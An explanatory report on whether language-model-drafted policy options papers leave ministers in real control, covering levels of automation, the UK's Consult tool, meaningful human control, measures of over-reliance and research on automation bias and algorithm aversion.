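# Do AI-Drafted Policy Options Keep Human Decision-Makers in Control?

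## What an AI-drafted options paper is and how governments use AI to write policy

An options paper is a document that sets out several courses of action for a decision-maker, with the case for and against each. Ministries routinely produce such papers, under various names. Officials do the reading and comparing, and a politician makes the choice and answers for it. In the last few years, officials have also had access to language models, which are AI systems trained on text that write in response to requests. A language model can draft an options paper in minutes, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, has little doubt that the technology will become a permanent part of policymaking. If the model writes the paper and the minister still picks the option, it is unclear how much of the decision the minister has made.

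### Who writes the paper and who decides

In most ministries a policy team writes the paper. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, writes that in the British process at its best, a departmental team and political advisers work on a proposal for months, test it against the evidence, cost it and consult experts. Senior officials usually clear the draft, and the minister's private office (the civil servants who manage the minister's diary and papers) controls when it reaches the minister. The minister then picks an option, asks for more work or sends the paper back. If the choice affects other departments, ministers have to agree, and a witness before the UK Parliament described the Cabinet secretariats as brokers between those who disagree.

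So decision-makers have always worked from problems that other people had already framed. The process also often falls short of the ideal. Gilbert recalls policies that four men made overnight in a room in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. A fair test of AI-drafted papers has to compare them with both hasty and careful policymaking.

Writing an options paper involves five jobs: reading the evidence, drawing up the option list (the courses of action the paper offers), estimating what each option would do, writing the stated trade-offs (what each option gains and gives up compared with the others), and, often, ranking the options. A language model can now attempt all five, though it may not do them equally well, and a ministry might not hand over all of them at once.

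An invented example shows why each job matters. A minister has £400m to help people who can't afford to heat their homes, and the paper on her desk gives her three options.

| Option | Measure | Households | Cost | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £200 rebate on heating bills | 2 million | £400m | Pays out within the year |
| B | £500 grant for the poorest households | 800,000 | £400m | Pays out within the year |
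| C | Insulation at £4,000 a home, which saves each household £350 a year for 20 years | 100,000 | £400m | Savings start a year later |

Every option spends the whole budget. A and B pay out £1 for each £1 spent. C saves households £35m a year, or £700m over the 20 years, which is £1.75 for each £1 spent before discounting. But A reaches twenty times as many homes as C. Before the minister saw any of this, someone had to choose £350 as the likely saving, and someone had to leave out every other use of the £400m, such as cheap loans for new boilers or a lower tariff for pensioners.

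### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers have had a vocabulary for this kind of sharing since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-step scale of how much of a decision the machine takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated these levels of automation. In slightly simplified words they run:

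1. The machine gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The machine lists all the alternatives.
3. The machine narrows them down to a few.
4. The machine suggests one.
5. The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The machine gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The machine acts, then always informs the person.
8. The machine acts, and informs the person only on request.
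9. The machine acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. The machine decides and acts without regard to the person.

An AI-drafted options paper is at level 2 if it lists every option and level 3 if it lists a selection. Nobody can list every way to spend £400m, so in practice almost any such paper is at level 3. The heating paper is at level 3 if the model cut a longer list down to A, B and C. If the model had written only "insulate 100,000 homes", the paper would be at level 4, because it would make a single recommendation. Marking one of three options as preferred is also enough to put a paper at level 4, even though it still lists the alternatives. From level 5 up, the machine also carries out the choice, whereas in the heating case officials would do that.

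On this scale, then, the options paper looks modest, one or two steps above no help at all. The 2000 paper supplies the reason to distrust that impression. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four functions that a machine can take over, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. The ten levels describe the selection of a decision. Analysis has its own low and high ends. At the low end a machine might extend a trend line, and at the higher end it combines several variables into a single value that stands in for all of them. (Sheridan himself noted in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.)

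Of the four functions in the heating paper, information acquisition was highly automated if the model searched for the studies and chose which ones to use. If it turned those studies into £350 a year, and then into £1.75 per pound, the analysis was highly automated too. Selection stays at level 3 and action at level 1. Saying "the AI only offers options" would be accurate about selection but would leave out acquisition and analysis, where the machine did most of the work.

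That work can determine which option the minister chooses. Suppose the model sums up each option in one figure. Option C ranks first on benefit per pound spent, A on the number of households helped, and B on the amount each poor household receives this winter. The ranking changes with the figure, even though the minister has the same three options each time and the model recommends none of them.

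### What governments do as of late 2026

The best-documented government tools are used early in this process, when officials gather and sort information. The UK government built Consult to analyse public responses to official consultations. According to a description published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in May 2025, the tool sends a series of requests to a language model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model first classifies each response as for or against the proposal. It then extracts topics from batches of responses, merges duplicates, rewords the topics neutrally and assigns each response to the relevant topics. Civil servants review the result and can edit it. DSIT states that the tool makes no policy decisions, which puts it at level 1 for selection, but it is near the top of the scale for analysis.

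Consult was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew some 2,000 responses. DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* described the tool as still in trial. The larger case came in October 2025, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government credited the tool with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

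The following figures on how well Consult sorted themes all come from the government, which built the tool. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a tool finds more of the right themes and adds fewer wrong ones. On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of human reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. In an earlier test, DSIT found that the model matched a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for two human labellers.

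The checking is the human part of the process. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers in the Scottish evaluation took a median of 23 seconds per response and left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. At that pace, the 22 hours of expert checking in the water review would cover about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total, so the experts either checked a sample or worked much faster. Sampling may be enough for counting themes, and the team did read stakeholder organisations' responses in full. Still, "experts checked the results" means much less than a person reading what the public wrote. In September 2026 the Incubator, the DSIT team behind Consult, was testing the tool on a few live consultations. It was not taking on new ones and planned a wider release for 2027.

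Other British bodies are working on the same task. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a second system for finding themes in responses. The housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, July 2026) describes a pilot that groups and summarises comments on local development plans.

Parliaments have mostly tried AI on legal text. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, Stokel-Walker (February 2026) reported that the Italian Senate uses it to cluster similar amendments and flag likely filibusters, and that Italy's Chamber of Deputies backs a project to summarise amendments and check bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies was adding an internal chat tool to Ulysses, its system for classifying legislative material. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the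 country's laws, tested in 2025 whether AI could write first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. In each of these cases, the policy already exists and AI helps with its wording or paperwork. The same is true of the US transport department's plan to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for rules.

AI use inside ministries is closer to drafting an options paper, and harder to see. Redbox, a British chat tool that summarised documents and drafted briefing notes, had 5,330 users at its peak. The government stopped developing it in 2025, partly because Microsoft and others now sell similar tools inside ordinary office software. Computer Weekly's *Technology is changing and so should the civil service* describes a demonstration at a 2024 civil service event in which Redbox analysed a document on the electricity grid's problems, then summarised the energy regulator's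 ideas for improving the grid. Such a summary is close to a list of options, although the ideas were the regulator's. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, a reposted news story and so weaker evidence, reports that 27% of respondents to the 2025 Civil Service People Survey, and 50% of those at the Treasury, said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The survey question was about time saved, so the figures don't show how many of those hours went into advice for ministers.

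The closest evidence of governments using AI to generate policy options comes from Australia. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. Some described using Microsoft's Copilot to write a first draft of a policy brief. Some used Copilot or ChatGPT for a preliminary view of an issue, its risks and possible solutions. One paid for ChatGPT on a personal iPad and used it for work without explicit authorisation. The researchers recruited participants through contacts and referrals, so the interviews show that the practice exists but not how common it is. The interviews also suggest that official inventories of AI tools miss some of this use.

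In Ireland, the rules on drafting with AI vary by government department. The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) reports ministers' answers to parliamentary questions in April. The Department of Finance tells staff not to use AI to generate memos for Government, the papers on which the Irish cabinet bases its decisions. The Department of Enterprise lets staff use AI for initial drafts and to support decision-making, provided they make their own value judgements. The Department of Transport allows AI first drafts of some official documents, which staff must then review and edit. In November, the Department of Public Expenditure told ministers that AI use across the public service was uneven and mainly involved drafting, summarising and processing documents, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026).

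No government is known to have published an option list drafted by a language model, but this is only weak evidence that governments don't use models this way. Advice to ministers often stays confidential, and once an official has edited a draft, readers can't tell that a model wrote the first version unless officials have to disclose it, as Ireland's Department of Children requires.

### Proposals to generate the options themselves

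Researchers have taken AI policy drafting further than governments admit to taking it. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a language model wrote a policy and revised it in rounds. The prompt set out the objectives, resource limits and descriptions of virtual stakeholders. The model criticised the draft from each stakeholder's perspective and suggested changes. It kept the changes that improved the overall fit with the requirements, wrote a new version and repeated the process. For a strategy against violent crime, the researchers judged the result more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a single plain request. They considered such drafts fit only to start a discussion led by people.

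Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, automated the narrowing of the list. Their subject was harm from AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested possible measures, 31 of them against political manipulation alone, which allows just over two billion combinations. A search program looked for good combinations by scoring each one:

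F = αM − βC + γD

Here M is the reduction in harm, C is an expert panel's rating of the cost, and D is public support for the measures. To get M, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and a model fitted to ordinary people's ratings scored how much milder the stories had become. M therefore reflects how people would perceive a measure's effect, which may differ a good deal from its actual effect.

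The user sets the weights α, β and γ. With equal weights, the program picked only a few cheap and popular measures, but when the weights emphasized harm reduction, it picked a long and varied set. Barnett and colleagues present this as a strength because policymakers can see the effects of different priorities, and they insist that people must interpret the results. It is a strength if the minister sets the weights, but if an analyst sets them or leaves them at their defaults, a good part of the political choice is made before the shortlist reaches her.

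### Two expectations

Some people expect the options format to keep the decision with the minister. She would have to compare the options, such as a rebate for many and a grant for the poorest, and this would reveal a value judgement that a single recommendation would hide. Her officials could spend the time AI saves them on checking. Most of the Australian officials whom Hart and colleagues interviewed similarly expected AI to augment public servants, and they pointed out that the law often requires a specific accountable officer to decide.

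The rival expectation is that the format makes approval easier and scrutiny rarer. Three tidy options with pros and cons look like finished work, and the minister may feel she has exercised judgement by ticking one. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It could affect the officials who check the draft as much as the minister. One of the Australian interviewees warned of "learned helplessness" among staff who lack the skills to question what the tools produce. Computer Weekly adds that language models tend to give standard answers unless the user pushes them, so a list can look varied and still leave out the radical option.

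The two expectations predict different outcomes when the paper is wrong. Suppose the insulation would save £200 a year instead of £350. Option C would then return £400m over 20 years, exactly what it cost, and lose its advantage over A and B. Under the first expectation, having to compare three options leads someone to check where the £350 came from. Under the second, the minister weighs the options carefully and picks C without anyone having checked the figure.

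## What it means to be in control of a decision, and how to measure it

The minister who picks option C when nobody has checked the £350 does decide in one obvious sense, because her signature releases the money. Whether she controls the decision is less clear. People use "control" for at least four things, and a minister can have some of them without the others:

- Legal authority to decide: the law or the rules of government name her as the person whose decision counts.
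- Power to change the outcome: if she picked B, or refused all three options, something different would happen.
- Understanding of the reasons: she knows why each option should work, how firm the figures are and what she gives up by choosing it.
- Influence over which options exist: she, or someone acting on her instructions, can add to the option list or strike things off it.

Authority, power and understanding don't always belong to the same person, even when no AI is involved. Suppose energy suppliers need a decision by five o'clock to get a rebate onto winter bills, and the minister receives the options paper at half past four. She has full authority but hardly any power, because refusing would mean no help this winter. An economist in her ministry may understand the options far better than she does but have no authority at all.

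AI drafting does not change who has legal authority over a decision. It is more likely to affect decision-makers' understanding and their influence over the list of options. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority works partly by forming the set of options, so people can have the illusion of a real choice even when they have many options. Ji's argument is philosophical and mostly concerns life decisions such as careers, but it applies at least as well to a list of policy options.

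### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Legal rules on automated decisions also use the word "meaningful", but with their own tests. A requirement that only asks for a human in the loop is easy to meet by seating someone in front of a button. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains why that isn't enough. The person may be able to influence one part of the process but not another that matters more morally. They may also lack information or misjudge what the machine can do. The paper therefore proposes two necessary conditions.

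Under the tracking condition, the decision-making system has to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances. The system includes people as well as software, so in the heating case it is the language model, the officials and the minister together. It meets the condition if it would have behaved differently, to match, had the reasons or the facts been different. They take this counterfactual test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but had learned to do so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An options paper can fail in the same way if a model puts insulation first because most of the documents it retrieved were about insulation. That ranking may suit this minister, but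 it would have been the same for a minister who cared only about this winter's bills.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, because the programmers know the machine's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same could easily happen in a ministry. The official who prompted the model knows that the £350 came from one small trial but assumes the economists will test it. The minister accepts that she will answer for the policy but assumes the official has checked the figure, so neither of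 them meets the condition. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies tracing to AI-assisted writing, where the test is whether the person directing the model understood the text and endorses it as their own. It would be reasonable to ask the official this before the policy paper goes to the minister.

The tracking condition covers the power to change the outcome, and it is demanding because the outcome has to vary with someone's reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise describes control as resting mainly on this alignment between outcomes and reasons, and less on a causal link between operator and machine. Tracking also covers influence over the option list, because a list that would look the same whatever the minister cared about doesn't respond to her reasons. The tracing condition covers understanding. Neither condition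 determines who has legal authority.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the tracked reasons to belong to designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the operator, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. This makes sense for a self-driving car, since society wants the car to obey traffic law whatever the passenger prefers, but it leaves a gap for policy decisions. An options paper on heating could reflect the priorities of the official who wrote the prompt and satisfy both conditions for meaningful human control, yet the decision still wouldn't be the minister's. For options papers, the tracking condition therefore has to specify that the reasons tracked are the minister's.

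It also matters which of her reasons the paper tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, distinguishes reasons close to an action from more distant ones, and notes that a system can track the close ones perfectly and fail to track the distant ones. A model that produces three options on two pages, as requested, has tracked her immediate wish. The options may still not serve her more distant aim of keeping poor pensioners warm, and she is less likely to notice that failure.

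### Rubber-stamping and justified deference

Rubber-stamping is giving formal approval without an examination that could have changed the outcome. This happens when nobody reads the paper, or when somebody reads it but nothing they found could have made a difference, for example because it arrived too late in the day.

Justified and unjustified deference can look identical from outside. Deference is justified if the person has good reason to trust the work before relying on it and can still step in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot defers to the system by default but can override it. Before any emergency, he has a duty to check, or have others check for him, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, responsibility for a later collision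 traces back to that omission. The system's designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

Automation bias is a tendency in how people think, and rubber-stamping is a behavior it can lead to, but each can occur without the other. A minister with no time may rubber-stamp a paper she distrusts. An official with a strong automation bias may spend hours on a draft but test it only against figures the model supplied.

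Three invented ministers show how far these definitions reach.

The time a decision-maker spends on a paper is a poor measure of her control over the decision. If she signs a sound paper in twenty seconds and would have signed an unsound one just as quickly, her signature by itself is a rubber stamp. But if she set the aims in the spring, sent back two earlier drafts and knows that an economist traced every figure to its source, the paper has already been examined, and she has good grounds for relying on that examination. Reviewers of the Scottish consultation took a median of 23 seconds per response but changed the themes for about 40% of responses, so their checks clearly could alter the result.

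Another minister studies her paper for a whole day, but the list omits the option that would have served her aims best, say cheap loans for new boilers. She has authority, she understands all three options, and her study could have changed her choice from C to B, so by the definition she hasn't rubber-stamped anything. She needn't suffer from automation bias either, since she might have trusted a list from her officials just as much. But she lacks influence over the list, and studying A, B and C further won't give her any. Her decision fails the tracking condition because her reasons favour the loans and the outcome can't follow them. It is therefore largely out of her control, even though she didn't rubber-stamp it.

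A third minister rejects every AI-written draft on principle, so her override rate is 100%. She visibly uses her authority and her power, but her refusals don't depend on anything in the drafts, so she examines them no more than a rubber-stamper would. Her principle is a reason, and a respectable one if she thinks elected governments shouldn't work from machine-written papers. If she then has her officials draw up a new list, she may control heating policy in all four senses. But if last year's rebate simply continues after she refuses, her predecessor has in effect made the decision.

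### Counting right and wrong advice

Experimenters mostly measure reliance, which is narrower than control. They give people advice that the experimenters know to be right or wrong, and count how often people follow it. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* that reliance is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. People short of time, for example, may rely on a system they don't much trust.

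Suppose an official makes 100 decisions with a machine's advice, and the advice is right in 80 of them. He follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. His over-reliance is therefore 70% (14 of 20) and his under-reliance is 5% (4 of 80), although his overall override rate of 10% might look like healthy scepticism. He rejects wrong advice in 6 cases, but rejecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee finding the right one, so at most 82 of his decisions are correct. He would have got 80 right by accepting every recommendation without reading it, so his review added at most two correct decisions.

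Two colleagues with the same override rate could have done much better or much worse:

| Official | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Override rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The official above | 76 | 14 | 10% | 70% | 5% | 82% |
| Overrides only wrong advice | 80 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
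| Overrides only right advice | 70 | 20 | 10% | 100% | 12.5% | 70% |

An override rate alone therefore shows little. Any of these three people could work at an agency that reports its staff changed 10% of the machine's recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same criticism of agreement rates, which 8 of the 22 studies it reviews report.

Agreement also doesn't show influence, because the official might have reached the same wrong answer unaided. To account for this, most of the studies in that review have people answer first, then see the advice and revise if they want to. Suppose our official had done so, and his first answer was right in 11 of the 20 cases where the machine was wrong. He kept that answer in 6 of the 11 and gave it up in 5. In the other 9 cases, he was wrong before he saw the advice. His over-reliance is still 70%, but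 the advice led him from a right answer to a wrong one in only 5 of the 11 cases where it could have, or 45%.

Over-reliance rates are hard to compare across studies that use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of only 1.7%. It counts a team as over-reliant only if the team had the right answer first and then dropped it, so the 1.7% is not comparable to a 70% rate of the kind in the table. Any of these rates also may not hold for ministries, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers.

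When the decision is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) attributes to Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the minister would have given insulation £100m of the £400m before reading anything. The paper recommends £300m, and she settles on £150m. The weight is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100), or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her original figure, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the recommendation in full.

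In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a weight of w means that people treat the advice as w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate, assuming they combine the two according to how precise they think each one is. At a weight of 0.25, the minister treats the paper as a third as precise as her own judgement. At 0.5, she treats them as equally precise. This fits the benchmark in *Stuck on Suggestions* that a weight of about a half is generally rational for well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate.

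The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the minister's starting point. If she had begun at £290m and ended at £270m, the weight would be −2, although she moved by only £20m. If she had begun at exactly £300m, the formula would divide by zero. The measure also requires a record of what she thought before she read the paper, and ministries rarely keep one.

### When no option is correct

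Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires a known correct answer, and a choice among policy options often has none. Someone who marked the insulation as correct and the rebate as a mistake would be grading the minister's values. The weight of advice can be calculated without a correct answer, but nobody can say that a weight of 0.8 is too high without knowing how good the advice was. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance becomes harder to detect, and potentially more consequential, in areas such as ethical judgement, where no clear benchmark exists.

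The measures still work on the factual parts of the paper, such as whether the evidence supports a saving of £350 a year. An experimenter could plant a wrong figure and count how many officials caught it. That would test how well officials check the paper, but it would not measure the choice itself.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than measurement, because the reasons for two options sometimes make neither one better, nor the two equally good. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. More information or computing power wouldn't settle the choice. In such cases a system cannot track the balance of reasons, because the reasons don't determine which option to choose. A system that calculates a winner anyway has to use weights that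 may not correspond to anything. Tracing is weakened too, since a person who endorses the result may be endorsing value judgements that she has never seen and doesn't share.

As one remedy, Kozlovski suggests future research on a system that detects such cases and hands them to a person. An options paper without a recommendation does something similar by leaving every choice to a person, which is probably the best philosophical argument for the format. But this only works if the weights aren't already built into the paper, for example through a choice to compare the options by benefit per pound.

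Pass-through is the share of a difference between two drafts that reappears as a difference between the decisions made from them. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it in an experiment on pension choices. To apply it to the heating budget, a ministry could produce two drafts from the same evidence, one recommending £300m for insulation and the other £100m, and give each to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials. Suppose those with the first draft allocate £230m on average and those with the second £170m. The drafts differ by £200m and the decisions by £60m, so pass-through is 30%. Because random assignment makes the two groups comparable, the ministry can measure pass-through without knowing the right amount or recording the officials' first opinions.

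How worrying a 30% pass-through is depends on why the drafts differ. If one draft includes a sound new study, decisions should follow it, and low pass-through would be the bad sign. But if both drafts rest on the same evidence and differ only because they came from different models or different runs of one model, then 30% of an arbitrary difference has ended up in policy.

Pass-through also requires that the two drafts differ on the same scale as the decisions. If one draft put the saving at £350 a year and the other at £200, an experimenter could report how many officials changed their choice, but couldn't express that number as a share of the difference between the drafts. And if both drafts omit the boiler loans, the measure won't register the omission.

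A complementary check, the mirror test, keeps the paper fixed and changes the person, to see whether a minister with different priorities would have chosen differently. It tests the tracking condition, and a private office could try it in an afternoon. One official plays a minister who cares most about the poorest households this winter, and another plays a minister who wants the largest total saving over 20 years. With the full table of heating options, the first should pick B and the second C. If the paper compares the options only by benefit per pound, both will probably pick C, and the real minister's priorities will have had little effect on the result.

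If one option is better on every count, ministers with different priorities should all choose it, so their agreement in the mirror test doesn't indicate a problem. Officials who role-play a set of priorities may also be poor stand-ins for people who hold them. Like pass-through, the mirror test misses whatever the list leaves out. The minister who studied her paper for a day would pass easily, because with other priorities she would have picked another of the three options, but she still wouldn't have known about the boiler loans.

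## Automation bias and the evidence for it

Automation bias can produce both commission errors and omission errors. An official makes what psychologists call a commission error when he follows the machine without checking it against other available information, or in spite of that information. He would do so if he cleared an AI-drafted paper that put the saving from insulation at £350 a year when a trial in the ministry's own files put it at £200. He makes an omission error when he fails to notice something because the machine didn't flag it, for example if the draft leaves out the boiler loans and he doesn't realise they are missing.

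Much of the early evidence on these errors comes from simulated cockpits, where a glance at the instruments was enough to check the machine.

### Students and pilots

The best-known experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

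The aid worked properly on 88 of 100 events. On six it gave no prompt, and on another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The average student handled this many correctly:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid's instruction was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
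| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, compared with 3% for those without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (their over-reliance rate). Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. But the bottom row of the table shows that the aided students did better overall. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on events where it was right and lowered the rate by about 52 points on events where it failed. With effects of that size, an aid does more harm than good once it fails on more than a fifth of events, although people would probably check more if it failed that often.

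The students scored 88.7, only slightly more than the 88 they would have scored by following the aid on every event. They got right between five and six of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but got wrong five of the 88 on which it was right.

The students followed the aid without believing it was infallible. On average they guessed that it was about 82% reliable, but the true figure was 94%, both for giving prompts and for giving correct ones. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. The correlation doesn't establish whether the feeling or the errors came first, but an official who thinks the model is responsible for the figures is in a similar position to those students.

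Ministries usually rely on a second reader to catch mistakes. Skitka tested a similar safeguard in a cockpit task with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and the pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve during the task, which makes the comparison with a busy ministry fairer than it might seem. Displaying "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either.

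Professionals made the same errors. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick reported on airline pilots who flew simulated flights that included automation failures. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message eventually shut the engine down, although pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not establish a fire. Some later recalled other signs of fire that had not appeared. If officials misremember in this way, asking them afterwards whether they checked a figure is not a reliable way to find out.

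The pilot study also casts doubt on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students did make fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps the pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Ministers answer to parliament for everything they sign, so they seem more comparable to the pilots than to the students.

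### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain omission and commission errors by how people divide their attention. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine is right for a long time.
2. The person has other work to do, and checking the machine takes time and turns up nothing, so he checks less.
3. Because the machine is still right, he pays no penalty for checking less.
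4. The lack of a penalty teaches him that checking is unnecessary, and he checks less again.
5. When the machine finally fails, he isn't looking, or he looks at the right information without taking it in.

When he notices a failure, he goes back to checking, at least for a while. Otherwise the cycle continues, because the failure feels to him like another success.

Each step is fairly sensible. Suppose one figure in 50 in AI-drafted papers is wrong, and an official takes 20 minutes to trace a figure to its source. He would spend nearly 17 hours for each error he found. Most managers would tell him to stop, and they'd be right for most figures. But a wrong figure of £350 could misdirect £400m, so not checking is a bad habit for the few figures on which the choice depends.

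Several results fit the account. In monitoring experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review, people who had other tasks to do caught more failures when the machine's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI. So improving the AI can make the final decision worse, at least when the person could still improve on its recommendations.

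The cockpit data fit the competition-for-attention explanation less well. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, those with the aid should have tracked the target better, but they didn't. They also found the session no easier. Their feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility may explain as much as the competition for attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault in the user, when errors with computer support have several causes and training or new procedures don't address all of them.

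### Workload, experience and degree of automation

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them about doctors using decision software. It pooled the few whose results could be combined and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% without advice would become about 25%. The effect is far smaller than the 65% in the cockpit study might suggest, partly because the 65% counts every wrong instruction that students followed, while the 26% counts only the errors added by the advice. The review linked automation bias to heavy workload, time pressure, complex tasks and inexperience with the task.

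Experience protects people unevenly against automation bias. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Among the pilots, however, those with more experience made more omission errors, and Dell'Acqua found that his results came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Ministers also rarely have experience in estimating what insulation saves.

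The amount of work given to the machine also matters. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. NASA slides on the subject describe the same trade-off between better performance when automation works and bigger problems when it fails.

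This is partly good news for an options paper without a recommendation, although the AI may still have narrowed the list of options. People in the experiments could also often see the raw information, whereas the minister sees the £350 figure but not the trial behind it.

### When people reject the machine

Other research finds that people use machine advice too little. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well MBA applicants would do, and let them choose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

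Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported nearly the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. People relied more on the same numerical advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

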